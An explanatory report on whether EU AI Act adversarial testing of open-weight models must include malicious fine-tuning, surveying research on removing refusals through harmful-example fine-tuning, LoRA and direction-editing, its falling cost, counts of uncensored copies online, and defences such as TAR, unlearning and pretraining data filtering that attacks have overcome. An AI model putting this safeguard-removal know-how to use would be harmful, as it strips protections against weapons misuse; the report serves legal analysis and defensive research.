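# Whether adversarial testing of open-weight AI models under EU law must include malicious fine-tuning

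## What is the testing duty, and why do open weights make it uncertain?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Companies that offer the most capable of these models in the EU must do adversarial testing, which means attacking their own model to find out what harm it could do. Some of these companies publish their models for anyone to download and change. The Act does not explicitly settle whether the testing must cover what people can do by changing the model.

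### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns input text into output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Developers set the weights through training, in which software predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the real fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The first round, pre-training, is usually by far the largest and runs through trillions of words. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a pre-trained model into a chat assistant, and a hospital might use it to train a model further on clinical notes.

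Developers also use fine-tuning to install trained refusals. They train the model on dangerous requests paired with polite refusals, or reward it for declining, until it is likely to refuse. The refusal behaviour is then stored in the weights, in the same file as everything else the model can do. An external filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the user's request or the model's answer and blocks what looks dangerous, without changing the weights. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. All such measures are called "safeguards".

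The Act distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. On that view, an external filter seems to be a component of the system around the model, whereas a trained refusal is part of the model.

### What a provider gives up by publishing the weights

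When a company runs a model on its own computers, users send and receive text but never get the model's weights. Because all of this text passes through the company's systems, the company can filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of misuse, close accounts and restrict risky features to vetted customers. If it sells fine-tuning as a service, it can also inspect the data that customers upload. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists filtering, continuous monitoring, refusal training and phased access among the measures providers are to use to keep risk acceptable. Most of these measures depend on the company controlling access to the weights.

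Once the company publishes the weights, it no longer stands there.

| Safeguard | Provider serves the model | Provider publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of training | Users cannot train it in without the provider's help | Holds until someone trains the material back in |
| Trained refusals | Users can only try to talk their way past them | Present in the released file, but anyone can try to train them away |
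| Filters on requests and answers | Provider runs them on every exchange | Run only if the person with the copy chooses to run them |
| Monitoring and account bans | Provider sees misuse and can cut off access | Provider cannot see private copies |
| Fixes after release | Provider replaces the model for everyone | Old copies stay in circulation |
| Terms of use | Provider can enforce them by closing the account | Still bind in law, with no technical effect |

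An open-weight model may also be available as a hosted service with filters and monitoring. Most ordinary users may well use it that way, but someone who wants to misuse it will download the weights instead.

Publishing a model's weights also removes the need to protect them from theft. Providers of closed models guard their weights partly because a thief could retrain them, but after a public release anyone can do that. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the security measures in the Code of Practice apply until the provider publicly releases the model or retires it.

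### Open-weight and open-source

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, run them and alter them. To count as open-source under the Act, it must also have a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute it, and its provider must publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of licences that do not qualify, such as those that permit only research or non-commercial use and those that require a further licence once the number of monthly users passes some limit. A model under such terms is open-weight but not open-source. Providers of either kind of model can keep their training data largely secret.

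The European Commission allows an open-source licence to restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the restriction is proportionate and non-discriminatory. Such a restriction may deter a company with lawyers, but it does not stop someone who already intends a crime, because the file on their computer is the same whatever the licence. The technical category is therefore the one that matters for malicious fine-tuning, although the legal category still determines which exemptions apply under the Act.

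### The duty and whom it binds

Paragraph 1(a) of *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Article 55 does not define adversarial testing or list the attacks it must include. Paragraph 1 also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

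A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever in the world it is based. This includes providers of free models, if they supply them as part of a commercial activity. Offering a model for direct download places it on the market, just as offering paid online access does.

EU law also defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) lists four such risks that providers following the Code of Practice must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capability; loss of control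 over the model; and harmful manipulation.

A model enters the class, called "systemic-risk models" for short, if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, the Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in total (*Article 51*, European Commission website, text as of 27 July 2026).

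A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which are word fragments. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Fine-tuning that model on 100 million more tokens would add about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original compute. Compute is a workable proxy for a model's capability at release, but it reflects almost none of the changes people make to the model afterwards.

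Open-weight models can cross the threshold. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights it published in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

A provider whose model meets the threshold for systemic risk must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model does not present such risk. However, the Commission does not accept mitigations, whether existing or planned, as grounds for that argument when the model is highly capable. A provider therefore cannot avoid Article 55 by showing that its model is very good at refusing harmful requests. Those refusals count later, as part of how the provider meets its duty to reduce the risk.

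### Why the open-source exemption does not help

The Act's lighter treatment of open-source models does not extend to testing. *Article 53* (on the European Commission's site) exempts open-source providers from preparing technical documentation for the authorities or an information package for firms that build on the model. A parallel provision exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Open-source providers must still meet the Act's copyright duties. These exemptions do not apply to Article 55, which contains the testing duty and has no open-source clause of its own.

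The second reason is that even the narrow relief does not apply to systemic-risk models. The last sentence of Article 53(2) excludes them, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that their providers must comply with every obligation whether or not the model is open-source. In its guidelines, the Commission justifies relief from transparency paperwork on the grounds that open release helps research and innovation and already provides a good deal of transparency. That reasoning does not justify relief from safety testing. Providers of open-weight systemic-risk models must therefore carry out adversarial testing, but it is unclear what the testing has to include.

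### The AI Office and the Code

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. It can request information from them and evaluate their models itself, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *EU AI Act* (2025). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

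Independent experts prepared the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the AI Office published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") sets out how providers of systemic-risk models can meet Article 55. Signatories may rely on it to show compliance, while other providers must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. CSET reported in July 2025 that Meta had announced it would not sign, so the wording of the Act itself matters a good deal for at least one company that has published weights above the threshold.

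### Two questions a fine-tuning test can answer

Malicious fine-tuning covers both safeguard removal and capability gain. If a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about growing a dangerous pathogen, someone with the weights can remove that safeguard by training the model to stop refusing. The attacker then gets only what the model could already do. Capability gain means training the model on relevant scientific material or practice problems so that it becomes better at the harmful task than it was at release. A determined attacker would presumably attempt both.

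A tester can separate the two by scoring the model three times on the same harmful task: as released (s₀), after safeguard removal (s₁), and after additional training for the task (s₂). The difference s₁ − s₀ measures the capability that the safeguards suppressed, and s₂ − s₁ measures the capability that the attacker added. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores out of 100 are 5, 60 and 65. The released model already had nearly all of the dangerous capability, but its refusals suppressed it. If the scores are instead 5, 10 and 60, most of the capability came from the attacker's additional training.

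In the first case, a refusal mechanism that survived retraining would be very valuable. In the second, refusals matter little, and the developer has to ask how useful the model is as a starting point and whether the attacker could have done as well with another model that is already public. That comparison concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already possible.

Tests that only count refusals can overstate or understate a model's risk. A retrained model that complies with every request looks alarming, but may be fairly harmless if it gets the science wrong. A model whose developer left dangerous material out of the training data may reveal little once its refusals are removed, yet learn the missing material quickly. Undoing that safeguard involves capability gain, because the attacker has to teach the model something.

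The difference s₂ − s₁ can overstate what the attacker added, because extra training sometimes brings out an ability that the model already had but a weak test missed. Testers use the word "elicitation" for getting a model to show the most it can do. Without enough elicitation, s₁ will be too low.

### What "the model" means

When a model stays on its provider's computers, the meaning of "adversarial testing of the model" is fairly clear. Outsiders can attack the model mainly through prompts or a fine-tuning service that the provider controls, so testers use the same methods. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders fine-tune the model outside the provider's control, and the phrase can then be read as either including or excluding tests of these modified versions.

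On the narrow reading, "the model" is the file as released. Testers use hostile prompts to try to get harmful output from it, and anyone who later retrains it has made a different model. The European Commission's guidelines give this reading some support. The Commission treats a provider's own later development as part of the same model but adds that "different considerations apply if another actor modifies the model".

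On the wide reading, "the model" includes both the released file and the modified versions that foreseeable attackers will make from it, because an open-weight model is likely to do the most harm in modified form. Supporters can point to *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, which lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the influences on systemic risk.

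Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that refuses 99 of every 100 hostile prompts. On the narrow reading, that is a strong test result. On the wide reading, the developer still has to find out what happens when somebody trains the refusals away, and perhaps also how dangerous the model becomes when somebody trains it to do harm. It would need those answers before release, because *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's site, calls for evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and because a developer cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

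## How easily does fine-tuning remove a model's ordinary safeguards?

Deliberate fine-tuning will probably remove most of a model's refusals, even if the model originally refused 99 of every 100 hostile prompts. Since 2023 researchers have removed trained refusals from open-weight models of many sizes, in some cases for a few dollars, and the altered models usually kept most of their general ability. The danger an altered model poses depends largely on the knowledge it contains, and ordinary refusal training leaves most of that knowledge in place.

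### Why refusals are shallow

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training mainly changes how the model responds to certain requests. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen probably still has whatever microbiology it learned earlier.

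Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied which parts of a model's answers refusal training affects. They gave 330 harmful requests to Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they compared the chat model with its pre-trained version, token by token, on harmful answers, the two differed mostly in the first few tokens. They also forced the pre-trained version, which had no refusal training, to begin its answers with a short refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

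A model's safeguards therefore depend largely on the first few words of its answer, and little prevents a harmful answer once something gets the model past its usual opening. The researchers attribute this to the training. People who write sample answers for a model almost never write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops, so the model sees few examples of changing course. When developers instead reward a model for declining, it soon stops producing harmful openings, so the training has little chance to correct what would follow them.

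These experiments used small models that are now old, but more recent work on harmless fine-tuning is consistent with their results. *DataShield* (2026) found that fine-tuned models could still recognise harmful prompts but complied more often overall.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

In general form, someone who wants to remove a safeguard is looking for a change to the weights, δ, that solves this problem:

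minimise L(θ₀ + δ) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ ; θ₀ + δ)

subject to A(θ₀ + δ) ≥ A(θ₀) − ε

Here θ₀ is the released weights, so the attacker starts from the model the developer has already trained. Each xᵢ is a request, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants in place of a refusal. The term p(yᵢ | xᵢ ; θ₀ + δ) is the probability that the altered model gives that answer. Its negative logarithm, the loss, is close to zero when the answer is nearly certain and large when it is unlikely. In the second line, A is the model's score on tests of general ability and ε is the drop the attacker will tolerate. Many attackers do not impose this limit explicitly. They train briefly on few examples, which keeps δ small, and check the model's ability afterwards.

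Refusal training solves much the same problem with refusals as the yᵢ, so the attacker can use the developer's own standard tools.

The loss of an answer is the sum of the losses of its tokens. Suppose refusal training has reduced the probability of a helpful first token to 0.001, while each later token has a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it. The first token then adds about 6.9 to the loss, and each later one about 0.7. Training tends to have the most effect where the loss is high, so it first changes the opening of the answer, where most of the safeguard is. Qi and colleagues observed this when they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four updates to the weights, and to 87.9% after six.

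### Training on harmful examples

The best-known early measurements come from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could pay to fine-tune. GPT-4 then graded the answers to 330 harmful requests, and the table shows the share of answers that received the worst grade. The starting rates differ between rows because the tests gave the models different standing instructions.

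| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| A common set of harmless instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| A second harmless set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. OpenAI screened customers' training data at the time but flagged none of the 100 harmful examples.

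Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* on two later model families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using about fifty harmful examples. They asked the Llama models questions about biological weapons before and after fine-tuning. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, although one 70-billion-parameter version complied much more often. The fine-tuned models complied with up to 95%. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related biology hardly changed, but their answers to harmless trivia questions scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower, with smaller drops in larger models.

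The Llama models included Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute is above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The researchers fine-tuned a compressed copy of it on eight data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which a small company can rent. Such a company could therefore remove the safeguards even from a model of the class that Article 55 covers, at least one with fairly ordinary refusal training like Llama 3's.

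*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found, for each, at least one effective attack that largely preserved the model's general ability.

### Weakening refusals by accident

The lower half of the table covers models fine-tuned with no attacker involved, on ordinary instructions and answers of the kind a company might use to make a model more helpful. These models still became several times more likely to give harmful answers. The researchers suggest that a model may partly forget its refusal training while it learns something else, or that training that rewards helpfulness may conflict with training that rewards refusal.

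Later studies confirm the effect on newer models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports it for open models and for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It also finds that harmfulness scores varied among five models given nearly the same harmless fine-tuning, so a single test run may give a poor estimate of the damage. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) states that fine-tuning for a particular field often lowers refusal rates substantially.

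The hospital that trains a model further on clinical notes could therefore unknowingly weaken the model's refusals. Accidental fine-tuning damage is usually less severe than deliberate removal of safeguards, and most people who cause it don't intend to misuse the model. But if they put the weakened model online, others can misuse it. A provider that tests only the released file would also miss this accidental damage, even though fine-tuning is one of the main reasons people download weights.

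### Training a small set of added weights

Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this memory use by freezing the released weights and training a much smaller set of additional ones.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) applied LoRA fine-tuning to what was then the most capable open-weight model. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6%). The researchers found no sign of lost ability, as the model's score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on a broad knowledge test and from 0.82 to 0.83 on a test of everyday reasoning. They used one GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data.

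A year later the price had fallen about a hundredfold. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing the refusals of Llama 3 8B took five minutes and cost less than $0.50, while Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. These figures cover only rented computing, so comparing them with the 2023 price somewhat overstates the fall. According to the same paper, such attacks took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The weights added by fine-tuning fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone with a copy of the original model can attach, so people who could not do the fine-tuning themselves can use someone else's.

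Prices for the largest models of 2026 are harder to find. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone leading safety training within dozens of steps. Costs rise with model size, and a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs more hardware than a hobbyist is likely to own. Still, ten or a hundred times the 2024 figure for a 70-billion-parameter model would be $25 or $250, which would deter almost nobody with a serious plan to do harm.

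### Editing the weights without training

Some attacks change a model's weights without training it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one pattern of internal activity closely tied to refusing. Without needing any examples of harmful answers, they edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce this pattern.

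The edit's success varied widely between models. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 14B gave harmful answers to 84.3%, while the edited Llama 2 70B did so for 4.4%. However, the Llama test included Meta's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text. Without that prompt, the edited Llama model's rate was 62.9%. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can write its system prompt, so the higher figure better indicates what an attacker can get.

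Direct edits often do less damage than fine-tuning, but not always. Dombrowski and colleagues found that direct edits left the quality of harmless answers roughly unchanged. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-4B lowered its scores on seven general tests by an average of about 12% of their original level, while a direct edit lowered them by less than 1%. In a second configuration of the same model, fine-tuning lowered the scores by 2.8% and the edit lowered them by 5.4%.

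Refusal now appears to depend on more than one internal pattern. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they correspond to distinct internal patterns, and that some components of refusal remain after an edit removes others. This might help newer models resist direct edits, and some developers of editing tools reported that older methods were failing on recent releases.

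In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested whether newer models better resist abliteration, an edit meant to stop a model refusing requests. The test compared five pairs of older and newer models, including Qwen3.8, Google's Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2. Each edited model was given 972 harmful requests. After an older type of edit, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. After a newer type of edit, they ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Only one of these increases, for Olmo under the older type of edit, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs.

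Some current models keep more of their refusals after editing than their predecessors did, and others keep fewer. Young applied the same limited search to every edit, with the same cap on one measure of change to the model, so a more persistent attacker might remove more refusals. All of these models had ordinary safety training, so the results don't cover defences built specifically to resist tampering.

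### How many altered copies are in circulation

The security research company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Its report, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and lists 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which are easier to run on home computers. With merged models and training datasets, the total came to 12,360 repositories. About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, when an automated tool made it possible to remove safeguards with little skill. Over the next four and a half months, about 338 appeared each month.

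The count could be too high or too low. An AI model sorted the search results, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. The company counted repositories, which can hold duplicates of the same weights, and it could not see private copies or models on other hosting sites. An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, using data up to March 2025. The two surveys used different search methods and definitions, so the small difference between their totals is weak evidence of whether the number of altered models has grown.

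Compressed copies also make the supply hard to shut off. One account that had published 936 of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs found that copies remained elsewhere. Careful developers also face this problem. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an undated opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of altered versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release in 2025.

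Most of these models are probably too small for the AI Act's testing duty. About 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 8 billion parameters would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach the 10^25-operation threshold, far more than developers normally use for a model of that size. The count is good evidence that many people can and want to remove safeguards and that they share the results, but it is much weaker evidence of how many dangerous models are in circulation.

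### From missing refusals to a dangerous model

Easily removed refusals make a model dangerous only if it can give real help with something harmful once it stops refusing. Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals of Llama 2-Chat 70B and still judged that the models of that time had limited scope for misuse.

A model may comply with a harmful request without giving a useful answer. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares two automatic measures, one that looks for refusals and one that looks for unsafe content, on 91,090 answers to harmful requests. They disagreed on 9,653 answers, and in 92% of those the first found no recognised refusal phrase but the second rated the answer safe. Young cites an experiment in which a direct edit to a model raised its unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Heavy tampering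 can also damage a model so much that it agrees to everything but, as Hossain and colleagues warn, may no longer be capable enough to help.

Dombrowski and colleagues try to capture both conditions in one number by multiplying the share of dangerous requests a model complies with by its accuracy on related multiple-choice questions. Their largest Llama model answered about 85% of the biology questions correctly. A model with that accuracy would score about 0.04 (0.05 × 0.85) if it complied with 5% of dangerous requests and about 0.81 if it complied with 95%.

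The measure is crude, as the researchers acknowledge. Each question had four options, so a model that knew no biology would get about 25% right by guessing. If it complied with 95% of requests, it would score 0.24, more than five times the intact large model's score, although its advice would be worthless. The questions were also harmless, and a model that answers them well may do worse on the practical problems of building a weapon.

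Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest, but nearly all the intact models scored below 0.05 because they refused almost everything. As released, a model with 1 billion parameters looked about as safe as one with 405 billion. After safeguard removal, the larger models scored clearly higher, which showed that refusals had hidden a difference in knowledge that anyone with the weights could bring out.

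Systemic-risk models are more likely to have dangerous knowledge behind their refusals than the small models that make up much of the public supply. But a generally capable model may still know little about a particular dangerous subject, and the provider can find out only by testing it with its refusals removed. A low score on that test would suggest that removing the safeguards adds little danger, but it would not show whether further fine-tuning could give the model new dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tested for such gains before it released gpt-oss.

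## Can safeguards be built that survive fine-tuning?

Safeguards added to a finished model have so far mostly delayed attackers. Casper and colleagues report that the best defence confirmed by outside testing resisted several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. A step is one update to the weights, computed from a small batch of examples. Developers of defences often claim more, reporting resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Models trained without dangerous material in their pre-training data have resisted fine-tuning for longer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports resistance to 10,000 steps, but in small models and for one field of knowledge.

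A successful attack has to make the model harmful and keep it capable, and a defence can try to prevent either. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen recent defences on this basis. Twelve try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse as it does.

### Training against simulated attacks

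The best-known attempt to block harmful learning is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, the developer's software repeatedly runs a short harmful fine-tuning attack on the current model, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the next attack achieves less. Zloczower and colleagues write the general form as:

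L_def(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

L_align is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model useful and likely to refuse harmful requests. θ′ is the model's weights after the simulated attack, R is a penalty for undesirable behaviour in the attacked model, and λ sets how much that penalty counts.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and that the model kept its benign capabilities. They assumed an attacker with limited computing power, such as enough for 500 steps. They excluded attackers who rely on hostile prompts. They also excluded anyone able to use a significant fraction of the original pre-training compute, since that person could train a model without safeguards.

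TAR was an advance on refusal training, but it did less well when other researchers tested it. Hossain and colleagues attacked the TAR-protected version of Llama 3 8B that TAR's developers had published. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, even before any attack, the protected model scored only about 0.18 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from not following the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison, partly because they considered it delicate and computationally demanding.

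A developer also has to choose the simulated attacks in advance. Casper and colleagues note that each existing method trains against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that a more varied set might give broader protection.

Some related defences don't simulate an attack at all. They train the model to keep refusing under any small disturbance to its weights or internal activity:

L_def(θ) = max L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ), over all δ in Δ

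Here Δ is the set of weight changes the developer plans for, and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. If Δ covers every change up to a certain size, the model should keep refusing anywhere within that distance of the released weights. An attacker who trains for long enough will move the weights beyond that distance.

### Making harmful fine-tuning wreck the model

Under the self-destruction approach, an attacker may still teach the model harmful answers, but doing so is meant to damage the model too badly for it to be usable.

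One such method, SEAM, works on gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights increases that loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for ordinary tasks. If the attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful loss, the loss on ordinary tasks changes by approximately:

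ΔL_b ≈ −η (g_h · g_b)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the attacker's step also improves ordinary performance. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients point in opposing directions, which makes the product negative, so a step towards harmful answers worsens ordinary performance. But this approximation holds only for small steps from the released weights. Both gradients change as the weights move, and nothing keeps them opposed after release.

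Two other methods have the same goal. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting model to produce a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Undoing this training is meant to also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

In practice, the damage to the model can be too small to deter an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues attacked Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, protected by CTRAP. At the strongest of their three attack settings, its harmfulness score rose from 0.028 to 0.521. Its average score on four general tests fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss of about 13% that many attackers would probably accept.

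### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers typically train the model on harmful and harmless texts so that its internal activity becomes useless on the harmful ones but stays the same on the harmless ones. RepNoise pushes the activity on harmful answers towards random noise. Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, pushes this activity in a direction unrelated to the original one.

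The evidence suggests that such a method mostly hides the knowledge rather than erasing it, so an attacker does not have to teach it again from the beginning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied several methods to Llama 3.1 8B and then retrained the model on the missing biology. It tested the model on WMDP-Bio, which has four-option questions on harmless topics related to biological weapons. Guessing scores about 25%. The table shows average results for the four strongest of five attack settings.

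| Method | Accuracy before the attack | Steps in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 20–33 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 23–33 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23–40 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30–40 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66–126 |

By the end of these runs, every model answered between 61% and 67% of the questions correctly. TAR lasted 126 steps, two to four times as long as most of the others, but that is still a very short training run. At the weakest setting, which changed the weights least per step, the TAR model answered only 30.7% of the questions correctly after 510 steps. A developer who tested only at that setting would have concluded that the safeguard was strong.

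An attacker may not need dangerous material to undo a safeguard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. Ten unrelated examples are unlikely to teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to stop the model from learning the material in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the data unfiltered for one model and removed text on dual-use biology for the others. Dual-use biology is knowledge that has legitimate scientific uses but could also help someone develop a biological weapon.

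The filter had two stages. Software first flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 specialist terms. A small language model trained to tell dual-use biology from ordinary biology could then check the flagged documents. The strong version of the filter skipped this second check and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller set used at the end of training. The weak version filtered the main set in the same way but applied the second check to the smaller set, removing 4.96% of it. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

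On the standard WMDP-Bio questions, always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy. To better measure what the models knew, the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the model with the strong filter 34.7%, and the model with the weak filter 33.9%. In a harder format that required judging each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

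Filtering hardly changed general ability. The unfiltered model scored 45.7% on a broad knowledge test, and the weakly filtered one scored 44.7%. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, they scored 76.6% and 76.7%. The researchers found no loss in abilities unrelated to the filtered topics, but they caution that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the filtered topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, and the researchers estimate that they were more than ten times as resistant as earlier defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text left the filtered models' dual-use knowledge unchanged, whereas the same training quickly undid circuit breaking. A hospital or company that adapts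 a filtered model is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

The longest attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run more. They think good training data may be the real obstacle. Their attack used an existing collection of 24,453 documents, whose creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Building a comparable collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and a truly dangerous one could be even harder to build. Nobody has yet measured how much the need for such data would slow an attacker.

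### What filtering cannot prevent

A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A search tool that finds the paper would presumably have much the same effect. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then included the text in the prompt.

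How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with the right paper, or a tool that finds it, could read it without the model's help. But a model can combine and explain sources that a novice would not understand. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also be worse at searching that field's literature, as human non-experts are, but they know of no test of this in large models.

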